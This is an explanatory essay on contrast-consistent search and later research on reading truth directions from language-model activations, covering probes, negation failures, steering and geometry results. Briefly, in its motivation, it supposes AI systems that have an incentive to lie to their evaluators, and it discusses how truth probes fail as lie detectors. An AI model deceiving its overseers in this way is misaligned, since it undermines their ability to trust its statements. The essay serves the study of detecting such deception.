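# Collin Burns's contrast-consistent search and the research on truth directions that followed

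## December 2022: finding answers in a model's activations without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) answers yes-no questions from a language model's internal state, without using the model's own answers or examples that a person has marked as right or wrong. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, by Burns, Ye and colleagues, introduced the method in December 2022, when Collin Burns was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. Burns and colleagues presented the work as a poster at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference. During 2023, other groups published other methods for reading truth from a model's internal state or steering a model toward it, and researchers have disputed ever since what such methods detect.

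A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation or hidden state. In GPT-J, an open model used in the CCS experiments, each list has 4,096 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,096 axes. A direction in that space is another list of the same length. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. For example, projecting the activation (2, 1) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. A direction is a truth direction if true statements tend to land at one end of the resulting scale and false ones at the other.

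A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations without changing the model itself. Linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations and turn it into a probability, are several years older than CCS. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted one to each layer of several image classifiers. In ResNet-50, a standard image model, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they probed. Layers can't add information about a picture that wasn't already in the pixels, but deeper layers made that information easier for a linear probe to read. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present in a readable form, but not whether the model uses it. Alain and Bengio also warned that a probe with too many inputs can fit noise, which makes its results meaningless.

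Their probes learned from labelled pictures. The novelty of CCS was to fit a probe for truth with no labels.

### The problem and the four claims

Burns and colleagues started from the problem that training can teach language models to produce false text. A model that learns by imitating human text will pick up common misconceptions. A chatbot rewarded for keeping users engaged may learn to produce compelling but false text. Human ratings help only when raters can recognize errors, since an error they miss can earn as much reward as a correct answer. Burns and colleagues argued that building larger models probably won't solve this problem, because it comes from the training objective rather than the models' abilities. They also considered future systems with an incentive to lie to their evaluators, which would make the systems' own statements poor evidence of what is true.

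Paul Christiano and colleagues had already posed a similar problem, which they called "eliciting latent knowledge". They treated it as a theoretical problem and required a solution to work even in the worst case. Burns's group treated it as an empirical problem on which they could make some progress with existing models. "Latent knowledge" here means information that researchers can recover from a model's activations even when its output does not state it. This definition does not require a model to have beliefs as people do.

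The framing of the paper comes down to four claims, and it is possible to accept some of them without the rest:

1. A language model can carry information about what is true that its output does not show.
2. The activations are the place to look for it, since training bends the output toward what people write or reward.
3. A single linear direction may separate true from false across tasks that otherwise have little in common.
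4. Researchers can find such a direction without labels, because truth obeys rules of logic that few other features in a model are likely to obey.

Burns has kept working on label-free methods. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a 2025 paper by Wen, Ankner, Burns and colleagues, reported an algorithm that needs no human labels and is competitive with training on human labels in tests of common misconceptions, mathematics and helpfulness.

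### How CCS works

The method relies on the fact that the answer to a clear-cut question cannot be both "Yes" and "No". For each question, the researchers write a contrast pair, which is two texts that are identical except that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". One must be true and the other false, and nobody has to know which. Other opposed labels also work. For the film review "I loved this movie", the researchers ask whether the sentiment is positive or negative, then append "positive" to one copy and "negative" to the other.

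They run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token, normally in the last layer. Within a pair, the two recordings differ because one text is true and the other false, which is the difference CCS needs. They also differ because the texts end in different words. To take out the effect of the words, the researchers compute the average of all the "Yes" activations and subtract it from each of them, and do the same for the "No" activations:

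h̃(yes) = h(yes) − μ(yes)

h̃(no) = h(no) − μ(no)

After this step the two groups share the same centre, and a probe can no longer separate them just by their averages.

The probe itself is a direction θ and a constant b. It projects the centred activation onto θ, adds b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)):

p = σ(θ · h̃ + b)

The result stands for the probability that the text is true. Each pair gives two such numbers, p(yes) and p(no), and training adjusts θ and b to make a loss, or penalty, as small as possible. The loss has two parts:

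consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence loss = min(p(yes), p(no))²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. But a probe can also bring it to zero by outputting 0.5 for every text, so CCS adds a confidence loss, which pushes the smaller of the two probabilities toward zero. The confidence loss isn't enough by itself, because it is zero for a probe that outputs 0 for every text. CCS averages the sum of the two losses over all the pairs. To answer a question after training, it averages the two estimates of "Yes", ½[p(yes) + 1 − p(no)], and compares the result with 0.5.

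| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Averaged "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

In the last two rows, a probe that gets every question right has the same loss as one that gets every question wrong, so the loss can't be used to tell which end of the direction means "true". The paper describes a way to settle this without labels by combining two statements, A and B, that fall at opposite ends, since "A and B" must then be false and "A or B" must be true. Its experiments instead score the probe both ways on each test set and keep the higher accuracy. The probe is still fitted without labels, but this choice uses one bit of information from the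 correct answers for each score and prevents any score from falling below 50%.

Another gap in the argument is that features other than truth might satisfy the loss. The argument works only if truth is nearly the only feature that flips between the two halves of a pair, but *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* later proved that arbitrary features satisfy the same consistency structure.

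### What the experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Two datasets cover the sentiment of reviews, two the topic of a text, two inference (such as whether a passage implies a given sentence), and two the choice of the more plausible cause, effect or story ending. The last two cover yes-no questions and everyday physical reasoning. Few of the items are plain factual claims about the world, so "true" in these experiments mostly means "has the right label". The team sampled 1,000 examples per dataset (500 for the smallest), used 60% for fitting and 40% for testing, and phrased each task in about nine different ways. They repeated the fitting ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss.

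"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" mainly compares contrast-consistent search with zero-shot accuracy, which is how often the model assigns the higher probability to the right answer when the prompt contains no worked examples. Models often assign a higher probability to one answer word regardless of the question, so the paper calibrates this baseline by shifting the threshold until half of the answers fall on each side. It uses logistic regression, a linear probe trained on the correct labels, as a ceiling.

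| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Top principal component | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 65.3% | 90.5% |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

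The means exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. On the other five models, CCS averages four points higher accuracy than the calibrated outputs. Its accuracy also varies about half as much with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points against 6.1. The paper's central result, which was not obvious in 2022, is that a method can perform this well without labels or access to the model's outputs.

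T5 alone accounts for more than half of CCS's average gain over calibrated zero-shot; over the other four models, the gain averages just under two points. CCS closes about a quarter of the distance between calibrated zero-shot and the supervised probe. The paper has good reason to exclude T0 from the comparison with zero-shot, but the T0 results show that CCS can miss a good linear direction. A supervised probe on T0's activations reached 90.5%, and CCS scored 13 points lower. Fitting CCS on all ten datasets together raised its accuracy on T0 to 84.8%, but raised the mean for the other models only from 71.2% to 71.5%.

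The evidence that one direction serves many tasks comes from transfer tests. The researchers fitted CCS on one dataset and tested it on the others, including tasks with different answer words. In most cases it did about as well as CCS fitted on the target dataset. A probe fitted only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly above the average without transfer. CCS is therefore unlikely to be learning a separate trick for each dataset. But the evaluation recentres the activations for each dataset and, for each test set, counts whichever end of the direction gives higher accuracy as "true". The transfer results therefore do not establish that the same end means "true" in both tasks.

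In the paper's best-known test of whether activations can hold information that the output lacks, the researchers put a string of absurd answers before each question. According to these answers, human life expectancy in the United States is 10 years, telescopes work by eye beams, and the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Language models tend to continue text in the way it began, so the researchers hoped this prefix would lead the model to answer wrongly. On UnifiedQA, a model built for question answering, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

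A footnote in the same paper considerably weakens the case for reading this result as a model outputting one answer while its activations carry another. UnifiedQA behaved in much the same way when the answers in the prefix were correct, so the prefix may have hurt accuracy because it was unlike the model's usual input. There was some sign of imitation, since the model gave more probability to numbers after a prefix with several numerical answers, but the paper calls the interpretation ambiguous. The prefix had little effect on the other models, and GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy even rose. Within UnifiedQA, CCS held up only in the encoder, the half of the network that reads the question. In the decoder, which writes the answer, CCS accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the accuracy of the outputs did.

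A less famous experiment gives cleaner evidence that a model's activations can hold information its outputs don't show. DeBERTa was trained to fill in blanked-out words, so its outputs carry little information about a text with no blanks. The researchers gave it Amazon reviews with no blanks, put the candidate label in the middle of the text, and read the activations at the end. CCS classified the reviews' sentiment with 93.7% accuracy, against 71.6% for the best method the researchers could devise using the outputs. However, the experiment tested only the sentiment of product reviews, and the outputs were uninformative by design, not because the model had been trained to conceal an answer.

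The paper also describes a method with no consistency loss. For each contrast pair, the method subtracts the centred "No" activation from the centred "Yes" activation. It then finds the top principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most, and sorts the questions by the sign of each difference's projection onto that direction. The texts in a pair are nearly identical apart from their truth, so truth should be the main thing left in the difference. This variant averaged 70.1%, about a point below CCS. Burns and his coauthors compare it to 2016 work by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found a gender direction in word representations from pairs such as "she" and "he". They took the result as evidence that truth is a prominent feature inside models and easy to find.

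### What the authors did not claim

Burns and colleagues state that CCS depends on a direction in the model's activations that a supervised probe could also have found. The model must be able to judge whether a text is true, and it must do so while processing the text. The paper leaves open when that happens. CCS as published handles only questions with two clear-cut answers, and the authors write that its reliability and the calibration of its probabilities should be improved.

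The largest gap is that no model in the experiments was actively lying. Burns and his coauthors knew of no setup for testing deception, and proposed lie detection as a stress test for later work. They suggested that the method might need changes to ensure it recovers whether a text is true and not merely what the model outputs. In commentary accompanying the paper, Burns also acknowledged that the results do not distinguish what a model "believes" from what a human would say. The two usually coincide on questions that people can answer, but the work was originally motivated by cases where they differ.

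### Two early readings, and a reply

Scott Emmons, a machine-learning researcher, thought readers were wrongly crediting the consistency loss for accuracy that came almost entirely from the contrast pairs. Without that loss, the principal-component variant and a related clustering method reached 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy in the figures that Emmons used. Both percentages are slightly higher in the current version of the paper.

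There is a mathematical reason for the near-tie, which Emmons credits to Nora Belrose. Let X be the projection of a centred "Yes" activation onto some direction and Y the projection of its "No" partner. Both have mean zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the projections lie far from zero, which is a form of confidence. The last term increases the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which is a form of consistency. The top principal component maximises this quantity, so choosing it favours much the same properties as minimising the CCS loss. Emmons's point counts against the special role of the new loss function, but it does not undermine the claim that one can find the direction without labels, since the simpler methods use none either.

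In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger reran a modified version of the original code on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, keeping only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. Random directions, with no training, averaged 75% on some of the easy datasets, partly because the scoring rule flips any result below 50%. Comparing CCS with a 50% baseline therefore overstates how well it works. CCS still did clearly better than random directions, and a single CCS probe fitted on all the datasets performed about as well as separate ones, which supports the idea of a shared direction.

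The shared direction was also far from unique. Roger ran CCS twenty times, forcing each new direction to be at right angles to all the previous ones, and accuracy declined only slightly. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Removing the mean-difference direction, the vector from the average activation of false statements to that of true ones, lowered the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%. That one direction therefore contained all the information a linear probe could use, and CCS had not found it. The CCS probes were also less consistent on new questions than the theory suggests. Their loss on held-out data sometimes exceeded 0.20, the loss a probe would get by answering 0.4 to everything. On GPT-J, adding "That's right!" after the answer lowered accuracy in the last layer.

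Burns welcomed the experiments in his reply to Roger but disputed some of the conclusions. He pointed out that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts the errors by a factor of five, and he doubted that random directions would do so well on most models and datasets. He had never claimed that the direction was unique. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, many directions will split them in the same way, so twenty directions need not represent twenty different notions of truth. He took the mean-difference result as a hint that there is just one such feature, which a modest extension of CCS might find. He agreed that future work should include comparisons with random probes and that nobody yet knew whether the feature corresponded to a model's beliefs. He also doubted that current models had beliefs in any deep sense.

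## April to July 2023: a trained lie detector and steering toward true answers

By July 2023, two more groups had published ways to detect truth from a model's activations. Unlike CCS, both methods used labelled examples. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier to flag false statements. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, found truth directions and then shifted a model's activations along them as it generated text. Only Li's group describes its work as following CCS.

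### A probe trained on labelled statements

Amos Azaria of Ariel University and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University argued that a language model needs some internal notion of truth to predict text well, because the words that follow a statement depend on whether it was true. For example, a text that says the sun orbits the Earth is likely to go on to call this an old misconception, while a text that says the Earth orbits the sun is more likely to move on to the other planets.

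A model can write a sentence that it internally represents as false. Azaria and Mitchell attribute this to models producing text one word at a time. Once a model has written "Pluto is the smallest", few correct endings remain, and GPT-4 completed the sentence with a false one. When there are many right endings, a wrong ending can also be more probable than any single right one, and models often pick words partly at random. Burns and colleagues attributed false outputs to the training objective, but Azaria and Mitchell's explanations don't require an incentive to mislead, so the "lying" in their paper's title does not imply an intent to deceive.

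To test the idea, Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they filled in sentences from tables. They made a statement such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" false by taking the number from another row. For the scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote well-known facts and their opposites, and the researchers dropped 48 that at least one of two human checkers questioned. The statements are plain factual claims about the world, unlike most of the CCS data.

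The probe is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. It takes the 4,096 activations from one layer of the model at the end of a statement and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Because the network is nonlinear, it can use patterns that no single direction captures. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about a particular topic, such as cities.

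| Method | Cities | Inventions | Elements | Animals | Companies | Facts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on LLaMA2-7b, layer 16 | 92.2% | 89.4% | 69.4% | 77.7% | 86.6% | 82.5% | 83.0% |
| Probe on OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | 81.3% | 72.7% | 62.0% | 60.6% | 81.2% | 68.2% | 71.0% |
| Same classifier on BERT | 53.6% | 55.4% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 55.3% | 53.0% | 54.3% |
| OPT-6.7b, asked with five examples | 54.2% | 48.0% | 56.8% | 56.4% | 55.4% | 51.5% | 53.7% |

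Guessing would score about 50%. The classifier did little better than that on the activations of BERT, an older language model, so the wording of the statements alone probably doesn't explain the results. The means of 71% and 83% come from the best of five layers, so they somewhat overstate the classifier's accuracy. The other layers averaged 64% to 69% on OPT and 71% to 81% on LLaMA2.

The probe did worse at the task Azaria and Mitchell proposed it for, catching a model's own false statements. They had OPT write 245 factual sentences, and three people checked them and judged just under half to be true. A probe trained on all six topics was 56% to 64% accurate, depending on the layer, and classified about 70% of the sentences as true. When the researchers used 30% of the sentences to choose a stricter cut-off, accuracy on the rest rose to between 65% and 71%. GPT-4 scored 84.4% when asked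 to judge the sentences. Some sentences were hard to label. For example, the judges marked the claim that Lima averages one hour of sunshine a day as false, though Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter.

Like Burns, Azaria and Mitchell claim that a model's activations carry information about truth that its output does not show. They also share his hope that one notion of truth applies across many topics. But they do not look for a single linear direction, and their probe depends on labels throughout.

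### Their case against CCS

Azaria and Mitchell give three practical reasons for not using CCS. CCS requires turning each statement into a question, running the model on two versions of the prompt, and training on data from the same dataset as the test. They add that CCS improves on zero-shot accuracy by only about 4%, compared with nearly 20% for their own method.

The need for two versions of each text is a real drawback, because CCS requires extra runs, while a probe that monitors a model as it writes can read activations the model has already computed. The objection about questions is weaker, since Burns and colleagues note that their setup extends easily to judging statements. The transfer tests count against the objection about training data, because CCS fitted on one dataset usually did about as well on another. CCS still needs a batch of unlabelled texts from the new dataset to compute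 the averages it subtracts, which is awkward for a single sentence in a chat.

Little can be learned about the two methods by comparing 4% with 20%, because the models, data and baselines all differ. CCS gained an average of 4 points over calibrated zero-shot. The 20 points are roughly the gap between the probe's 71% on OPT and a zero-shot baseline that never exceeded 52%. The gain from CCS would be 8.4 points if measured against uncalibrated outputs. In the same CCS experiments, a linear probe trained with labels beat the uncalibrated outputs by 20.9 points, though it had the advantage of being trained and tested on the same dataset. Labels and a weak baseline could therefore account for much of the difference. Azaria and Mitchell did not run CCS on their own statements.

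Changes between versions of the paper suggest that Azaria and Mitchell did not start from CCS, although they do not rule out that the pair already knew of it. The version posted in April 2023 already contains the argument from prediction, the dataset, the classifier and the OPT results, but its review of earlier work does not mention CCS. The comparison with CCS appears in the version published that December. Both versions describe the paper's focus on using activations to judge generated statements as unique.

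Their classifier became a common subject of later research. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) both rebuilt it.

### The test on negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the supervised probe and CCS on LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers. They reasoned that a probe for truth should handle the word "not", so if it accepts "The earth orbits the sun", it should reject "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

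They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe using the original data and 10,000 additional statements about capitals, and kept the best of ten training runs. They then negated some statements about scientific facts and companies. For the "affirmative training" results below, the probes were trained only on affirmative statements from other topics. For the "extended training" results, they were also trained on the affirmative statements from the tested topic and on labelled negations from the other negated topic.

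| Statements tested | Training | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Affirmative | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts | Affirmative | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts | Extended | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | Affirmative | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Negated companies | Affirmative | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Negated companies | Extended | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

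When the probes were trained on affirmative statements, five of the six scores on negated statements were below 50%. A probe that ignored negation would score about 18% on the negated facts, because it would give each negated sentence the same label as the original. The actual scores of 37% to 41% suggest that negation changed the probes' outputs, but not reliably in the right direction. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere. Azaria and Mitchell's illustrative examples could not have exposed this, because only two contain a negation, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress", and both are false.

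The test covered only late layers, but Azaria and Mitchell had their best results halfway or two-thirds of the way through their models. Commenters on *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter account of the work, objected to the choice of layers. One reported that the best probe on a newer, 80-layer LLaMA model was at layer 22. The negation failure might have been smaller in the middle layers of LLaMA 30b. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark offered a different explanation for the failure in October 2023.

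Levinstein and Herrmann also objected to labels more generally, because researchers can train only on statements that people can label with confidence. Among such statements, truth nearly coincides with other properties, such as being commonly believed or easy to check online. More training data would rule out some of these properties but not all. This objection favors methods without labels, such as CCS, which makes the result for CCS more important.

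CCS did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann fitted it to pairs made of a simple sentence and its negation. It reached a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. The scoring rule makes 50% the minimum, so this is practically chance. In the last layer, a nonlinear version of the probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated sentences 0.04. It had learned to detect negation, which satisfies the CCS loss perfectly because one sentence in every pair gets 1 and the other gets 0. Subtracting each group's average was supposed to prevent this, but a nonlinear probe can use differences that remain when the averages match. Linear probes, the kind used in the original CCS experiments, scored 53% to 56%.

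These results come from one model, LLaMA, and two small topics. LLaMA is autoregressive, meaning that it reads and writes text from left to right, and CCS was already weak on this type of model. The only autoregressive model in the original experiments was GPT-J. Bashkansky and colleagues (2023) investigated this weakness in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* and reported improvements. The failure still matters, because a sentence and its negation are the simplest contrast pair.

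The accompanying conceptual argument is that logical consistency cannot single out truth. For example, the probabilities of "this statement is true and commonly believed" and its negation, "this statement is false or not commonly believed", add up to 1, just as the probabilities of "this statement is true" and "this statement is false" do.

This identity does not carry over directly to CCS. A probe that computed "true and commonly believed" for both texts of a pair would output 0 for both whenever the truth was obscure, and the consistency loss would penalize it heavily. The probe can avoid the penalty only by applying a different rule to the negated text. The experiment shows that a probe can distinguish which text is negated, so this requirement gives CCS little protection.

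Levinstein and Herrmann also doubted that an accurate probe would reveal what a model believes. Someone could predict share prices accurately by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong, but the predictions would not be the uncle's opinions. Drawing on work by Jacqueline Harding, they required that an activation pattern carry information about truth, that the model use the pattern in its task, and that the pattern be capable of misrepresenting the truth.

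Like Azaria and Mitchell, they thought that tracking truth could help a model predict text, so they did not conclude that models lack beliefs, and they left open Burns's claim that models carry information about what is true. They rejected the claim that logical consistency is enough to find that information, and their results did not support a truth direction shared across tasks.

### Inference-Time Intervention

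Li's group, at Harvard University, read a model's activations, then changed them and measured what happened to its answers. The researchers write, "We follow CCS by eliciting latent knowledge directly from internal activations." In the same passage they say "it is unclear if their directions are causal or merely correlated" to a model's processing of truth, and they set out to test this. They also thank Burns for helpful discussions. They acknowledge that the steering technique came from earlier researchers, who had added vectors to activations to change the style of a model's text, among other things.

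The experiments use TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, written to draw out common misconceptions. Each question comes with several true and false answers, which gives 5,918 labelled question-and-answer pairs. The method works on attention heads, the components in each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head produces its own short vector, and LLaMA-7B, the main model, has 1,024 heads.

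1. Run each question with one of its answers through the model, and record every head's activation at the last token.
2. Fit a linear probe to each head, using the labels, and rank the heads by accuracy on pairs kept out of training. The best head reached 83.3%, while many were no better than chance.
3. Select the top 48 heads. For each one, find a truth direction θ and the standard deviation σ of the activations along it.
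4. While the model writes, shift the output of each selected head at every token:

h → h + α·σ·θ

The number α sets the size of the shift in standard deviations, so α = 15 produces a shift far beyond the usual variation along that direction. Because the added vector is constant, it requires almost no extra computation, and developers can build it permanently into the model. Li and colleagues chose the values 48 and 15 by testing combinations on a tenth of the TruthfulQA questions.

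In their main result, Li and colleagues report that the truthfulness of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, but these figures are the truth score multiplied by a score for being informative. The truth score alone rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. The gap between the two measures is larger for Vicuna, another LLaMA variant, which reached 88.6% on truth and 74.0% on the combined score. A model can avoid falsehood by answering "I have no comment", and stronger steering produced more such answers.

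On LLaMA-7B, putting worked examples in the prompt beat steering. With 5% of the questions available to each, few-shot prompting reached a combined score of 49.5% and steering reached 43.5%, from a baseline of 30.5%. Their truth scores were almost equal, at 49.5% and 49.1%, so steering scored lower mainly because its answers were less informative. Using both methods together brought the combined score to 51.4%.

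When LLaMA-7B had to rank given answers instead of writing its own, steering raised its accuracy only from 25.7% to 25.9%, while few-shot prompting raised it to 32.5%. Steering may therefore have worked partly by making the model's written answers more guarded. Asked whether most Korean women have had plastic surgery, the unsteered model correctly answered no, and the steered model replied that there is no reliable data. But steering also corrected some false answers. Asked about smashing a mirror, the model first answered that it brings seven years of bad luck, and after steering it answered that the mirror breaks into pieces.

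The directions had some effect beyond TruthfulQA. Without retuning, steering raised multiple-choice accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 46.6% to 51.3%. It also raised accuracy by 1.5 points on trivia questions and 4.5 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects.

### Which direction to push along

Li and colleagues compared several directions on LLaMA-7B and chose the best strength for each one separately.

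| Direction | α | True and informative | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4% | 34.7% |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 36.3% |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% |

Steering with the mean-difference direction worked far better than steering with the trained probe's weights, even though the probe is the better classifier. The shape of the data may explain this. Suppose that false activations centre on (0, 0) and true ones on (1, 1), and that both groups have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second. The best linear classifier divides the difference between the centres on each axis by the variance on that axis, so it points along (1, 0.25) and gives little weight to the noisier second axis. This helps it tell the groups apart, but a false activation has to move along (1, 1) to reach the region where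 the true ones lie.

Li and colleagues infer that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful answers. Random directions barely changed the output even at twenty standard deviations, so the size of the shift alone does not explain the effect of the mean difference. The experiment shows that outputs respond to an artificially large shift, but not that the model relies on this direction without intervention. The labels also come from a test of misconceptions, so the direction could partly represent caution about popular beliefs.

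The comparison is a poor test of CCS. The researchers needed labels to build the pairs, each made of one true and one false answer to the same question, and again to decide which end of the direction meant "true". More importantly, the two answers in a pair differ in much besides truth, unlike the two halves of an original contrast pair. Even so, the CCS direction came within 1.4 points of the probe weights.

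Li's group holds most firmly to two of Burns's four claims, the ones about hidden information and where to find it. They measured a 40-point gap between "knowing" and "telling", meaning between a probe's accuracy and that of the model's generated answers. This exaggerates the gap, because a probe choosing between true and false gets about half right by guessing, while a model writing freely can't rely on guessing in the same way. They used 48 directions, one for each selected head, instead of one shared direction. Within a head, a second probe at right angles to the first still beat chance, so they described truth as occupying a subspace rather than a single direction. They used labels to find these directions, but a few labelled examples were enough to bring a head's direction close to its final position, and they suspected that unsupervised methods could find it too.

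## October 2023: the geometry of true and false statements, and representation engineering

The failures on negated statements had at least two possible causes. Models might lack any general representation of truth, or researchers might have trained their probes on data in which some other feature correlated with truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built cleaner datasets to test these explanations. In the same month, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed tools for reading and changing many concepts inside a model in *Representation Engineering*, with truth and honesty as their most detailed example.

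### Separating truth from probability

Samuel Marks of Northeastern University and Max Tegmark of MIT restricted "truth" to factual statements, and chose statements simple enough that a model was unlikely to get them wrong through ignorance. They filled in templates to make 1,496 statements about cities ("The city of Baghdad is in China"), 354 about Spanish words, and 3,960 comparing two numbers, half with "larger than" and half with "smaller than". They also negated the city and Spanish statements, and joined city statements with "and" or "or". Within each set little varies except truth, but the sets differ a lot, so a probe that transfers between them can't rely on one topic or sentence form. For harder tests they took less uniform statements from earlier work, including Azaria and Mitchell's company statements.

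Language models learn to predict text, so a probe might be detecting how probable a statement is rather than whether it is true. Negated statements help distinguish the two. For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability is 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and 0.95 for those about Spanish words, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country. A probe that detects probability should therefore do badly on negated statements.

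Marks and Tegmark also made a control set of 10,000 passages of nonfactual text, each ending in either the token that LLaMA-13B ranked most likely or the one it ranked 100th. A probe trained on these passages can learn probability but not truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their datasets still can't separate truth from common belief.

### Plots and transfer

To decide which activations to study, Marks and Tegmark ran a model on a false statement (Chicago is in Canada) and a true one (Toronto is in Canada), each followed by a request to label it "TRUE" or "FALSE". They copied single activations from the true run into the false run and measured how far the answer moved toward "TRUE". In LLaMA-2-13B, one influential group of activations was at the statement's last word and full stop. Marks and Tegmark interpreted this group as holding a summary of the statement, including whether it is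 true.

They then plotted these activations along their top two principal components. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements separate visibly within each simple dataset. In the 7B model, number comparisons instead cluster by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appears. In the 13B model, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, so true statements of one kind lie on the same side as false statements of the other. In the 70B model, the two kinds share a direction. For city statements and their negations, the directions separating true from false in the 13B model are opposite in early layers, at right angles further on, and shared in later layers.

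In the first version of the paper, Marks and Tegmark explained the right angle by supposing that the model represents both truth and another feature, such as a close association between a city and a country. Suppose truth lies along (1, 1) and association along (−1, 1). True affirmative statements about cities are high on both, so they differ from false ones by (1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 2). True negated statements are high on truth and low on association, which gives (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0). A probe trained on either set alone would be useless on the other, even though the model has a truth direction that works for both. Adding the two differences gives (2, 2), which points along the truth direction. On this account, probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negations because truth and association were never separated in their training data. Marks and Tegmark also considered that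 a model might have separate truth features for different kinds of statement, and they were not certain which explanation was right.

Transfer tests support a shared direction in the larger models. On the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons scored above 95% on the Spanish statements with all three fitting methods Marks and Tegmark used. Probes trained on the likely and unlikely passages did well on the Spanish statements but worse than chance on some sets where truth and probability diverge. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data helped mainly with negated Spanish statements. All these probes use centred data and have no constant term, so the tests assess only the direction. The paper's first version reported that the training data often didn't determine where to put the cut-off along that direction.

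In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues reproduced one way such a direction can arise. They trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements. The model first memorized individual facts and only later separated true from false statements linearly, which improved its predictions. This fits Azaria and Mitchell's argument that tracking truth helps a model predict what comes next.

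### The best separator and the best lever

Li's group had found that steering with the mean-difference direction worked better than steering with the weights of a trained probe. Marks and Tegmark turned the same direction into a classifier, which they call a mass-mean probe. With μ⁺ and μ⁻ as the average activations of true and false statements, they define

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(x) = σ(θᵀx)

For test data of the same kind as the training data, they add a correction:

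p(x) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary together within each of the true and false groups. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, the corrected direction Σ⁻¹θ is the one logistic regression finds with unlimited data.

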